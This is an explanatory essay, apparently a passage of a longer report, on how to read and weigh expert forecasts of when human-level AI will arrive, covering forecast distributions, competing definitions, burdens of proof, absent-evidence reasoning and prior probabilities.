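# Burdens of proof and expert disagreement over when human-level AI will arrive

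## What is being forecast, and how the forecasts have moved

Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that can do most human work at least as well as people can. Researchers, company leaders and forecasters disagree by decades about when it will arrive, and a few think it already has. Each side often tells the other to prove its case.

People who have to plan cannot wait for that dispute to end. Suppose an adviser with no special knowledge of the field must tell a government in December 2026 whether to plan for human-level AI arriving by the end of 2031. Many of the people she asks will name a year, which is a poor answer to her question.

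### Why a single year misleads

Specialists use the word *timeline* for a probability distribution over the dates at which some defined level of AI might arrive. When they name one year they often mean the median, the date by which they think arrival is as likely as not. Suppose the adviser asks two of them, Ruth and Paul, and both say 2040. Behind that answer lie these distributions, in which every number is assumed:

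| Chance of human-level AI by the end of | 2031 | 2040 | 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5% | 50% | 95% |
| Paul | 30% | 50% | 65% |

Ruth thinks a fairly well-understood amount of engineering remains and expects it to take about fourteen years. Paul thinks today's methods will either reach human-level AI soon or stall, and if they stall he has little idea what comes next. Their shared median doesn't show that Paul's probability on the adviser's question is six times Ruth's (calculated). A government might well fund preparations at 30% but not at 5%.

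Real forecasters can differ in the opposite way, agreeing about the early dates and disagreeing about the late ones. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) gives each author's forecast of when an AI will be so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo and Halstead both gave a 10% chance of this by January 2027, and Lifland's 10% date was only five months later. Their medians ran from November 2027 to January 2030. But Kokotajlo was 90% sure of it by April 2030, while Lifland's 90% date was October 2070. All three forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so an adviser who wants a probability without that assumption would have to allow separately for a slowdown.

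A named year can also be the mode, the single most likely year, which usually falls well before the median because arrival can come very late but cannot come before today. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues named their 2025 scenario *AI 2027* after the mode, and later added a note saying so and explaining that their medians were somewhat later. *Broad Timelines*, a 2026 essay by the philosopher Toby Ord for Forethought, examines a distribution Kokotajlo gave later for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It peaks in 2028, but Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance for dates beyond 2050. Ord points out that most listeners would take "four years" to mean "between three and five", a far narrower range than Kokotajlo's.

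### What would count as arrival

Two forecasters can also give different dates because they are forecasting different events. Surveys usually use the term *high-level machine intelligence*, or HLMI, which has had two meanings. In an earlier survey, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom defined it as AI that can do most professions at least as well as a typical person. The research group AI Impacts uses a stricter definition in its later surveys, under which unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts asks separately about *full automation of labour*, the point when machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The two AI Impacts questions are worded similarly, but the median answers in the 2023 survey were 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for full automation.

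These wordings are easy to confuse. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the policy research organisation RAND, at one point attaches the older and easier HLMI wording to results from the newer survey.

*Transformative AI* is defined by its consequences. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or bigger than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because that definition leaves so much to judgement, he added a more detailed test that AI could pass in any of three ways. It could be able to do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do, unaided and at roughly human cost,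 the tasks that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of world wages in 2016. Or an AI-based technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons could itself be the main driver. Only the second, based on jobs and wages, comes close to human-level AI in the ordinary sense. A system that sped up science enough could be transformative while lacking many abilities people have.

*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is the most popular label, but its definition is the least settled. OpenAI's charter defines it by performance on most economically valuable work. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define it by the mental abilities of a well-educated adult, measured with tests adapted from human psychology. Sarma and colleagues report that GPT-4 scored 27% on that scale and GPT-5 scored 57%. The forecasting site Metaculus, which combines many users' predictions, needs checkable criteria, and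 its definition of AGI sets a lower bar than many others. Specialist forecasters often set a higher bar, requiring AI to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Forecasters who agree on a definition of human-level AI may still be predicting different events. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages. *Capability* is reached when the first system with the ability exists, probably inside the company that built it. *Deployment* comes when widely used products and workflows include that ability. *Societal transformation* begins when the effects on productivity, jobs, security or international politics become large enough to measure. Computer scientists tend to forecast capability and economists tend to forecast transformation, so a computer scientist who predicts "AGI by 2030" and an economist who predicts "no major labor impact until 2045" may both be right.

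Experts disagree about how long the gaps between stages will last. Productivity rose across American manufacturing two to four decades after factories began adopting electricity. Software spreads faster. ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable AI might help with its own adoption. Different stages matter to different ministries. Security officials need to know about capability, since a dangerous system can matter before anyone sells it, while a labour ministry can watch for effects on employment and usually has longer to respond.

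Clearer definitions do not end the disagreement. The RAND review also notes that people who have similar training, work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### The claim that it has already happened

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, quotes a fuller account of the briefing, in which Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". He gave no threshold for AGI that anyone could check. Siegler took the announcement for marketing.

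A February 2026 article in *Nature* also argued that the frontier models of the time should already count as AGI. Ord sets the bar somewhat higher but accepts that the matter is debatable. He compares it to hikers climbing into a cloud, who cannot say at which step they entered it, though "inside the cloud" was a useful idea when they were planning the route from below. For planning, the adviser needs an observable condition, such as a share of jobs or tasks, more than she needs a decision about what counts as AGI.

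### From 2016 to 2025

Ten years ago the contested claim was much weaker. In a long essay in May 2016, Karnofsky argued that there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. He called that figure moderately robust, and said he was highly confident that a thorough investigation would put the chance at 1% or more.

He began with surveys, and thought the most useful was Müller and Bostrom's poll of leading researchers. The median answer for when there would be a 10% chance of HLMI was 2024 and the mean was 2034, both inside his window. He gave this little weight because he thought respondents were answering off the cuff, and he saw possible biases in both directions. Enthusiasts might be more likely to respond, but people projecting from past progress might overlook how fast money and researchers were now entering the field. He also found comparisons between computers and the brain's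 processing power of little help.

Karnofsky relied mostly on conversations with three young researchers, Dario Amodei (who now runs Anthropic), Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt. They and a few others had been listing the "core open problems", kinds of reasoning that people could do and machines could not. Karnofsky reports that the list was not clearly long, that many items might share a solution, and that none clearly required decades of trial and error. He wrote that he could have assigned a much lower probability if the list had been longer and more varied. For comparison, he could name several slow steps ahead for meat grown from stem cells, and he gave it a 5% chance or less of competing with ordinary meat within the same twenty years.

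This was weak evidence for an outsider, and Karnofsky admitted it. The advisers were his friends and not a representative sample, and nobody had documented most of the conversations.

He also answered two objections. The first was that AI researchers had raised false alarms before. He replied that he could find one period of clear overestimation, and that researchers had been fairly circumspect since the 1970s. The second was that so extreme a claim needs extreme support. He partly conceded this, accepting a "reasonably high burden of argumentation". But two transitions of comparable size had occurred within the past 10,000 years, including the industrial one within the past 300, and he had met very few people who thought a third was highly unlikely in the next few centuries, so he refused to start from an overwhelming presumption against it. Open Philanthropy still called the 10% claim "very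 contentious" in a later note.

Five years later, in *AI Timelines*, Karnofsky put the probability at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. His figure for 2036 had barely changed, though five of the twenty years had passed. By then he could cite a set of technical reports, most of which had outside reviewers. He conceded that no robust expert consensus supported him and that the question had no established field of experts.

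The larger shift came around and after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. According to Sarma and colleagues, the Metaculus median for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026. The AI Impacts median for HLMI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The vocabulary changed too. The policy researcher Helen Toner observed in 2025 that a "short" timeline had once meant ten to twenty years and a "long" one thirty years or more, if AGI came this century at all. By the time she wrote, Amodei expected AI systems comparable to a country of highly intelligent people by 2026 or 2027, and almost certainly by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI who is well known for long timelines, put his median for the full automation of remote work at 2045, twenty years away.

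Sarma and colleagues see a stronger signal in the fact that surveys, forecasting sites and computing-based models have moved in the same direction. This agreement is some evidence, but less than the number of methods suggests, because the people behind them watched the same products appear and often read one another's work. Individual forecasters also did not all move steadily in one direction. Between 2023 and early 2026, Kokotajlo's dates moved later while Erdil's moved earlier.

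### Where views stood in late 2026

In 2026 AI advanced faster than several forecasters had expected. The evaluation group METR measures software tasks by how long a human expert needs to do them, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds about half the time. On 14 January, when the best measured model stood at about five hours, the forecaster Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, gave a median forecast of 24 hours for the best model by December. By early March METR had put a new model at roughly 12 hours, with an error range from 5.3 to 66. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged her software forecasts "much too conservative" with ten months still to go. In November AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. A week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035, according to the AI-risk writer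 Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Machines can check the answers in both programming and proof, so these surprises are less direct evidence about progress in nursing or management.

Dates for broader milestones came forward too. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median for the automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August it had moved to November 2027. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration. Under even the most aggressive of Kokotajlo and colleagues' model-based distributions, a speed-up as large as the one they inferred from METR's figures had less than a 4% chance. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues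 (2026) brought their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, warning that they had written it quickly and that the modelling might contain errors.

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has also publicly shortened his forecast. In April he thought AGI was very likely within five years, in June he said three to five, and in October two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's Chinese-language article *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Kanchwala reports the same October forecast in *'It's Soon'* and says Hassabis uses "AGI" to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities.

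The table gives the most recent statement for each group, with its date.

| Group | View | Event forecast | Date of view | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company leaders who say it has begun | Brockman: we may be in the "AGI era" | AGI, no threshold given | September 2026 | Siegler |
| Company leaders who expect it soon | Hassabis: two to three years | Human-level cognition across a broad range | October 2026 | Kanchwala |
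| Specialist forecasters | 35–65% before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Forecasting site | Metaculus: median about 2033 | AGI by the site's own criteria | Early 2026 | Sarma and colleagues |
| Advocates of broad timelines | Ord: median 2038, 80% interval from 3 to 100 years | Transformative AI | 2026 | Forethought |
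| Specialists with long timelines | Erdil: median 2045 | Full automation of remote work | 2025 | Forethought |
| Published AI researchers | Median 2047 | HLMI, every task | 2023 | Sarma and colleagues |

The oldest forecasts give the latest arrival dates, so some of the spread may reflect what people had seen of AI when they answered. Ord's row also shows how much the debate has changed since 2016, when Karnofsky had to defend a chance of at least 10% that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years. Ord gives about a 20% chance that it will arrive within five.

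Few of these figures answer the adviser's question directly. Ord's one-in-five estimate (taken from his essay) covers almost exactly her period, but it is for an event more drastic than human-level AI. If nobody deliberately slows development, the specialists' probability by the end of 2031 must be at least as high as their 35–65% (calculated). The Metaculus median implies a probability of less than 50% by her date (calculated), using criteria that are easier to meet than many others. She has to decide which event the government is planning for before she can compare these forecasts.

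## Stating the claim and who has to prove it

Suppose Paul, the imaginary specialist, tells the adviser there is a 30% chance of human-level AI by 31 December 2031. He defines it as AI that can do the tasks that fill most of the country's paid working hours, at least as well as the people now doing them. She can use this forecast because it has a date, a probability and a definition that a statistician could roughly check in 2032. The definition covers nursing and bricklaying as well as office work, so a forecast about remote jobs alone would not settle the claim. It also concerns what AI can do, whether or not employers have bought it.

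The reply she is most likely to hear is that AGI is not coming soon. That sentence contains no date and no number, and people use it to make at least four different claims:

- Human-level AI is more likely to arrive after 2031 than before.
- The chance that it arrives by then is below 1%.
- Nobody can give a meaningful probability.
- Whatever the chance is, the subject does not deserve attention now.

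Paul's median is 2040, so he too thinks a later date is more likely. Someone who tells the adviser only that the median is later has not yet disagreed with him or given her a reason to dismiss his forecast. Ord, in his essay for Forethought, suspects that much of the argument over timelines is like this. One person stresses that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another that ten or twenty years is more likely. Both claims are true on Ord's own distribution.

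Putting the chance below 1% is a real disagreement even with Ruth, the other imaginary specialist, who expects a long wait but still puts it at 5%.

Anyone who says that nobody can give a probability must also stop calling early arrival unlikely, because "unlikely" is itself a vague probability. The government still has to decide what to do in the meantime. For several hundred years, Scottish courts had a third verdict, *not proven*, for cases where the jury did not want to declare the accused not guilty but could not find guilt beyond reasonable doubt. Ross explains in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the accused then walked free, just as after a verdict of not guilty. Similarly, a government that withholds judgement about AI and makes no plans is in the same position as one that is sure nothing will happen.

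Whether the subject deserves attention depends partly on what anyone could usefully do about it. One minister might accept Paul's 30% and still think it too early to act, while another might put the chance at 1% and want a small team working on it. Toner says that before ChatGPT, sceptics saw no evidence that AI would become very advanced within, say, thirty years, so they argued that people should ignore worries about it and work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. She thinks this was a sensible position at the time. But a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily imply a low probability, nor does a low probability necessarily mean that no preparation is needed. Ord imagines a mayor who hears that the volcano beside the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year, but carries on as if it won't because the experts find that outcome credible too.

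### Three burdens

Someone who says "the burden of proof is on you" may be asking the other side to give reasons first (the burden in argument), to find more evidence (the burden of evidence), or to meet some standard before anyone acts (the burden for action). It helps to treat these three burdens separately.

The burden of proof in an argument is the duty to give reasons or lose the dispute by default. The usual rule is that whoever asserts must prove. Walton (1988), in *Burden of Proof*, adds a distinction that settles much of the dispute over AI. When one person asserts a claim and the other only doubts it, only the first has to prove anything, but when they assert opposite claims, both do. So a listener who asks Paul where his 30% comes from doesn't have to prove anything, but if she says "there will be no human-level AI by 2031", she has to give reasons too.

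Debaters do better if they stay on the doubting side. Someone who offers weak arguments when she could simply demand proof makes a mistake that Walton, borrowing from the nineteenth-century logician Richard Whately, compares to that of an army that could easily hold its fort but marches out to fight in the open and loses. This advice helps people win debates, but it is little use to an adviser who wants to know what is likely.

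Courts avoid this manoeuvring because the law assigns the burdens. In the model Macagno and Walton (2012) describe, the law fixes who must prove the final point and to what standard, and who must bring evidence on a particular issue at a particular stage. For instance, a prosecutor has to prove guilt, but a defendant who pleads insanity has to prove it. The law also uses presumptions. *A theory of presumption for everyday argumentation* (Godden and Walton, 2007) defines a presumption as a status attached to a claim that shifts the burden of proof. If someone has been missing for seven years without explanation, a court may presume death until evidence of life turns up.

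*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) notes that scholars disagree about how far these legal methods suit ordinary argument. The argument over AI also has no judge, but the legal practice of assigning burdens issue by issue is still worth copying. Paul must support his 30%, but if Ruth answers that a shortage of electricity will halt progress before 2031, she has raised a new issue and should support that claim herself.

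The burden of evidence is the amount of evidence it takes to move from a starting probability to the probability someone claims. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Legal Concept of Evidence* uses a blood test to illustrate how to measure it. Suppose the culprit's blood type matches the accused's, and half of all possible suspects share that type. A match is certain if the accused is guilty and 50% likely if he is innocent, so guilt makes a match twice as likely. If only a quarter of the suspects share the type, guilt makes a match four times as likely. This ratio is the *Bayes factor*, and multiplying the starting odds by it gives the new odds. A starting chance of 20% means odds of 1 to 4, so a Bayes factor of four brings the odds to 4 to 4, or 50%.

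Evidence can move people a long way without bringing them to agreement. Walton recalls *The Great Debate*, a Canadian television programme whose audience voted before and after two speakers argued. The speaker who gained votes won, even if most of the audience still disagreed with that speaker. Likewise, an argument that raises the adviser's probability of human-level AI by 2031 from 1% to 10% has an impressive Bayes factor of eleven (calculated), but she would still think human-level AI by then unlikely.

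The burden for action is how probable an event must be before preparing for it is worth the cost. It can be very low. In another of Walton's examples, Larry picks up a gun without knowing whether it is loaded. He should handle it as if it were, though he has no evidence that it is. Criminal courts set their standard very high instead. A civil claim in principle succeeds at any probability above 50%, while writers on criminal law often assume 90% or 95% for the sake of discussion, since courts refuse to name a figure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal scholar Kaplan derived such standards from the costs of the two possible mistakes. On his account, a court should convict only if the probability of guilt is greater than

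1 / (1 + *D*ag / *D*ci),

where *D*ag is the harm of acquitting a guilty person and *D*ci the harm of convicting an innocent one. If the harms are equal the threshold is 50%. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad, it is about 91% (calculated).

The harms in this formula affect what the court should do at a given probability of guilt, but not the probability itself. Similarly, the danger of being unprepared for human-level AI can justify preparing even when the probability that it is near is low, but that danger is not evidence that it is near.

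Different people can carry these burdens in the same conversation. Suppose the adviser starts from a 20% chance of human-level AI by the end of 2031 (assumed, here and in the examples below). Paul speaks first and says 30%, so he has the burden in argument. His burden of evidence is light, because a Bayes factor of about 1.7 would take the adviser from 20% to 30% (calculated). Ruth has only asked questions and owes no argument. But to bring the adviser down to her own 5%, she needs evidence that is nearly five times as likely if human-level AI won't arrive by then as if it will (calculated). A two-person team to track what AI can do in public services might be worth its cost even at 5%, so neither of them would have to persuade the adviser any further to justify it, while a plan to retrain a tenth of the workforce might not be worth its cost even at 30%.

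Aijaz and colleagues, in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, similarly distinguish the duty to supply arguments from the support a person needs for an attitude to a claim. They argue that giving one side a greater duty to argue can help even people who want only the truth. They think unequal standards of support arise only where people want something more, such as to reach a decision or convert someone. If they are right, Ruth may fairly ask Paul to argue first, but the adviser should not believe Ruth on weaker evidence than she would accept from Paul.

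### When missing evidence counts

Sceptics point out that nobody has demonstrated that human-level AI is near, and their opponents reply that nobody has found an obstacle that will stop it. Without further support, each is an *argument from ignorance*, which treats a claim as false because nobody has proved it, or as true because nobody has disproved it.

Such arguments are sometimes sound. If a thorough FBI investigation finds no evidence that Bob is a spy, Walton says, the investigators may tentatively conclude that he isn't one. The burden of proof can also decide a dispute. Suppose a customer sues a dry cleaner over a lost dress but has no receipt, and the cleaner's books have no record of the dress. She loses because she had to prove that she handed it over. She could not win by pointing out that the cleaner can't prove he never received it.

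Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, works out when failing to find evidence for a claim should lower its probability. The person must be unsure of the claim beforehand, must actually have looked, and must have looked for something more likely to turn up if the claim is true than if it is false. She must also take account of everything else she knows. A lack of tracks in the snow around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, unless a friend staying there likes to cover up bear tracks. Stephens adds that his argument gives the direction of the change but not its size.

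For human-level AI, it matters how much the missing evidence lowers the probability. Suppose the adviser looks for an occupation in which AI has already replaced most of the workers, and finds none. Assume the probability that such an occupation would exist by now is 30% if human-level AI will arrive by 2031, and 10% if it won't. Finding none is then 70% likely if it will arrive by 2031 and 90% likely if it won't, so her probability of arrival by 2031 falls from 20% to about 16% (calculated). The sceptic is right that the missing evidence counts, but it doesn't count for much. Finding none in the middle of 2031 would be much stronger evidence. If such an occupation would by then be 95% likely with human-level AI only months away, and still 10% likely otherwise (both assumed), finding none would lower her probability from 20% to about 1% (calculated).

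A company may keep a human-level system private for some time, so the lack of a public demonstration is weaker evidence that no such system exists than it would be if companies released every system immediately.

Eva and Hartmann (2017), in *When No Reason For Is A Reason Against*, prove that missing arguments, like missing observations, can count against a claim. Suppose a person does not know how many good arguments for a claim exist. The more there are, the more likely the claim is to be true, and the more likely she is to have come across one. If she has come across none, the claim becomes less probable. They admit that the same reasoning applies equally to the opposite claim. A person who has seen no good argument that human-level AI will arrive by 2031, and never asks whether she has seen a good argument that it won't, has what they call "selective epistemic vision". They defend the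 one-sided version only for special cases, such as green goblins, where perhaps the only possible argument against their existence is that nobody has any reason to believe in them. Human-level AI is not such a case, because sceptics offer positive reasons to expect a long wait.

### Where the burden lies now

In her April 2025 essay *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, Toner recalled that predicting human-level AI before 2050 had once been a bold claim that required strong evidence. In a 2016 essay, Karnofsky had written 8,500 words to argue that the chance of human-level AI by 2036 was more than 10%. Toner argued that because even "long" timelines had become so short, forecasts of such AI within decades no longer needed special defence.

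This point is mainly about the burden of proof in argument, and there it is persuasive. A claim needs no proof in a discussion where everyone already accepts it. The point helps less with the adviser's question, because someone who now accepts a date of 2045 has conceded nothing about 2031.

Readers disputed even the wider claim. One replied that timelines had shortened only among people Toner knew about in tech circles. The reader reported that two months earlier someone had asked a room full of leading computational physicists whether AI might soon replace them, and they had laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The reader acknowledged that the physicists might not know the latest AI, and that the technologists might not know how hard physics is. The physicists know their own work well, so their doubt is some evidence about physics, but "not in our lifetimes" is a forecast covering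 several decades and needs more evidence than their laughter.

Another reader held that the burden was still on those who expect human-level AI soon, or that at best one should be unsure which side is more credible. The reader cited a survey in which most AI researchers doubted that current approaches would lead to AGI, and the scepticism of expert forecasters. This, too, concerns how much evidence there is. Doubts about current approaches tend to imply later dates, though researchers may find new approaches. Being unsure which side is right is a poor reason to dismiss the idea that human-level AI could arrive soon. An adviser who gave Paul's and Ruth's estimates equal weight would end up at 17.5% (calculated).

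By May 2026, Schubert (2026) was arguing in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* that the burden of proof had shifted to the sceptics. His instincts are conservative, and he prefers measured trends to long chains of speculation. In his account, earlier forecasts relied on shaky comparisons between computers and brains, but forecasters could now use METR's measurements of what AI systems can do and the fast-growing sums customers were paying for them. He grants that many people call AI a bubble, but thinks this objection applies better to share prices than to spending by people who use the products every day. Very long timelines would require revenue growth to slow dramatically, and he puts the burden of proof on those who predict that.

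Yarrow Bouchard replied to Schubert that a trend proves nothing without an explanation of what causes it and why it should continue. Useful but narrow AI or an investment bubble could produce the same revenue figures. In the longer discussion of *The tables have turned on AI sceptics* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Bouchard notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $100 million in 2023 to $30 billion in 2026, a factor of 300. Six more years at that rate would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion, about 24 times the world's present output. A sandwich chain with revenue of $4.2 billion, growing at 15% a year, would also outgrow today's American economy in about 65 years (calculated), but nobody treats that growth as evidence that it will invent AGI.

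A defender of the revenue argument answered that the argument does not require the trend to continue forever. Language models bring in more revenue as they become more useful, so revenue on the scale of the world economy would strongly suggest that they could do much of the world's work. The argument therefore depends on how far revenue grows before growth slows.

Bouchard's arithmetic weakens Schubert's case in a way neither of them spells out. On almost any view, growth has to slow dramatically from its recent rate within a few years, so a forecast is not improbable just because it requires a slowdown. Their main disagreement seems to be over whether growth will slow before or after AI can do most human work. The sceptics also have a burden of proof. Showing that the revenue curve is weak evidence only returns the adviser to the probability she held before she saw it. Bouchard's further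 claim that it is "more likely" that AGI will just not be invented needs its own support.

One sceptic in the thread avoided the quarrel over the burden of proof by offering to bet a nominal sum, such as $20 to charity, that Anthropic's annualised revenue would be below $200 billion on 1 June 2027. The bet has a specific quantity and date, and neither side has to prove its case first. With equal stakes, offering it makes sense only for someone who thinks revenue is more likely than not to be below that figure. But the bet is about revenue, so either side could lose it and still be right about human-level AI.

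A denial with a date attached is a forecast like any other. *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, the title of another post on the same forum, predicts the state of the world on a named day, just as "human-level AI by 2028" does. Suppose the adviser's starting chance is 10% for the end of 2028 and, as before, 20% for the end of 2031. The evidence each forecaster needs then depends on how sure he or she claims to be:

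| Forecast | Starting probability (assumed) | Confidence claimed (assumed) | Bayes factor needed (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI by the end of 2028 | 10% | 50% | 9 |
| Human-level AI by the end of 2028 | 10% | 90% | 81 |
| No human-level AI by the end of 2031 | 80% | 80% | 1 (no further evidence) |
| No human-level AI by the end of 2031 | 80% | 90% | About 2 |
| No human-level AI by the end of 2031 | 80% | 99% | About 25 |

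A sceptic who is 80% sure needs no evidence beyond the starting probability, but one who is 99% sure needs much stronger evidence than someone who thinks 2028 is as likely as not. These results depend heavily on the adviser's starting probability. If she had begun with a 1% chance for 2031, the sceptic who is 99% sure would need no further evidence, and Paul would need a Bayes factor of about 42 (calculated) to justify his 30%. Two people with different starting probabilities can therefore agree about all the evidence and still disagree about which of them has more to prove.

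## Setting a starting probability before looking at AI itself

The adviser simply assumed a starting chance of 20%, and much of the last section's arithmetic depended on it. She needs a better reason for her starting figure, which statisticians call a *prior*. One way to set a prior is to use only history, such as how often the world changes on this scale and how long ambitious research usually takes. This method ignores everything known about AI systems, including what they can do, how much revenue they bring in and what researchers think of them.

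In *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021), Karnofsky proposed a way to turn a gut reaction into a starting probability, or prior. He was defending his estimate of a more than 10% chance that by 2036 AI would be able to automate everything people do to advance science and technology. He expected many readers to find this too wild, as he once had. He suggested that people who react this way usually have in mind some simple, relevant way of looking at the claim that makes it seem very unlikely, whatever the detailed case for it. For example, a founder might say her start-up will be the next Google. There may be millions of start-ups, and nearly all of them end up nothing like Google, even when their founders expect it. Her claim therefore has a low prior, and she can then try to show how her company differs from the others.

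This helps the adviser, who can weigh evidence against a prior of 1 in 1,000 but not against "too wild". Karnofsky looked for priors that might lie behind the reaction to AI, including ones based on the number of centuries in history, the steadiness of economic growth and the failure of AI research so far. As in 2016, he gave little weight to the complaint that people have overhyped AI before.

### Few centuries can be the most important one

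Karnofsky gave a 15–30% chance that this is the most important century in human history, mainly because advanced AI might lead to a stable civilisation spread across the galaxy. The objection is that this century is only one of many. Humans have been around for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, a century picked at random has at best a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

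MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, makes a similar argument about people. He asks whether those alive today are among the million most influential people who will ever live, measuring influence by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a given sum directly instead of investing it. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million, and raising it to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A medical trial that barely reaches the usual standard of statistical significance gives a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as decisive. The arguments that AI will settle humanity's future are informal, and MacAskill doesn't see why they should count for much more than one such trial.

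He also finds the conclusion suspicious. If someone deals a pack of cards and they come out in perfect order, the most likely explanation is that nobody shuffled them. Likewise, a person who concludes that she lives at the turning point of all history should suspect a mistake in her reasoning. People have believed this about their own time before. In ancient China, the philosopher Li Si told the ruler of Qin that his chance to unify the world was "the one moment in 10,000 ages".

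Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that the tiny prior depends on assuming humanity will survive to have an enormous future. Many who think this is a decisive time do so because humanity might not survive. If *N* is the number of people still to come, in millions, the prior should be the average of 1/*N* over all the possible futures. That can be far larger than 1 divided by the average *N*, because the average of 1/*N* depends mostly on short futures, whereas the average *N* depends mostly on long ones. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, the million most influential are 1 in 7,700 people, so the prior is at least 10% of that, or 1 in 77,000 (calculated).

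Karnofsky replies that people know more about their place in history than a random draw allows for. Civilisation is only about 10,000 years old, and the world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all the time before. If there is a 10% chance that people will launch a galaxy-wide civilisation within the next hundred centuries, each of those centuries has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most. He admits that this is still about a hundred times lower than his own estimate. MacAskill agrees that rapid growth is the best argument for thinking the present unusual, since such growth cannot last. Even at 2% a year, after 10,000 years the economy would be producing 10<sup>19</sup> times today's world output for every atom in the galaxy. But he thinks this shows only that the most influential time may well fall within the next few thousand years.

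The adviser can leave most of this dispute alone. She needs to know whether AI will be able to do most human work by 2031, and that could happen even if some later century turns out to matter more. A low prior for "most important century" limits the probability of advanced AI only to the extent that such AI would make this century the most important:

P(AI this century) ≤ P(most important century) / P(most important century, given AI).

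Karnofsky's own estimates imply a last term of 25% or more (calculated). Combined with a prior of 1 in 1,000, that would cap the chance of transformative AI this century at 0.4%. If the last term is 1%, the cap rises to 10%, and at 0.1% there is no cap (all calculated). The argument therefore counts strongly against the whole story, in which AI arrives soon and decides the future of the galaxy, but only weakly against the arrival alone.

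Karnofsky worries more generally about arguments of this type. Somebody will presumably live in the most important century, and it is dangerous to reason in a way that would reliably lead those people to deny that they do. A low prior avoids this danger if evidence can realistically overcome it, but a prior that takes a Bayes factor of 10 million to overcome comes close to ruling the conclusion out in advance.

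### Economic growth has been steady for two centuries

For more than 200 years the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year. According to Karnofsky, AI that could take over scientific research might raise that to 100% a year or more. The sceptic points out that the world does not change that fast. If such a change were close, growth should already be speeding up, but in 2021 it was stagnating in the most developed economies. Karnofsky thought this a reasonable view, and said it made him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier, a range that covers the adviser's whole period.

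His main answer was that two centuries are a small part of economic history. Growth has mostly accelerated over thousands of years, and an Open Philanthropy analysis that projected this pattern forward put explosive growth between 2043 and 2065. He did not rely on those dates. According to the analysis itself, its model cannot fully account for a change as sudden as the industrial revolution. People have also had fewer children as they have become richer, which could hold back the acceleration. Researchers still dispute whether the record shows continuous acceleration or a series of very different periods, each with faster growth than the one before. MacAskill cites evidence that growth in the leading economies is already slowing, and forecasts that population changes will slow it further by the end of the century.

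This leaves long-run growth very uncertain. But two centuries of steady growth are a good reason to start from a low probability that AI will have transformed the economy by 2031. They are a much weaker reason to doubt Paul's forecast, which is only about what AI will be able to do.

### Seventy years without success

Researchers have been trying to build human-level AI since a conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and sceptics often treat their failure so far as a strong reason to expect more failure. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) calculated how strong a reason it is. He asked what someone should expect if they had gone into isolation in 1956 and learned each year only how much effort had gone into AI and that nobody had yet built AGI. By AGI he meant computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as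 any human, for no more money.

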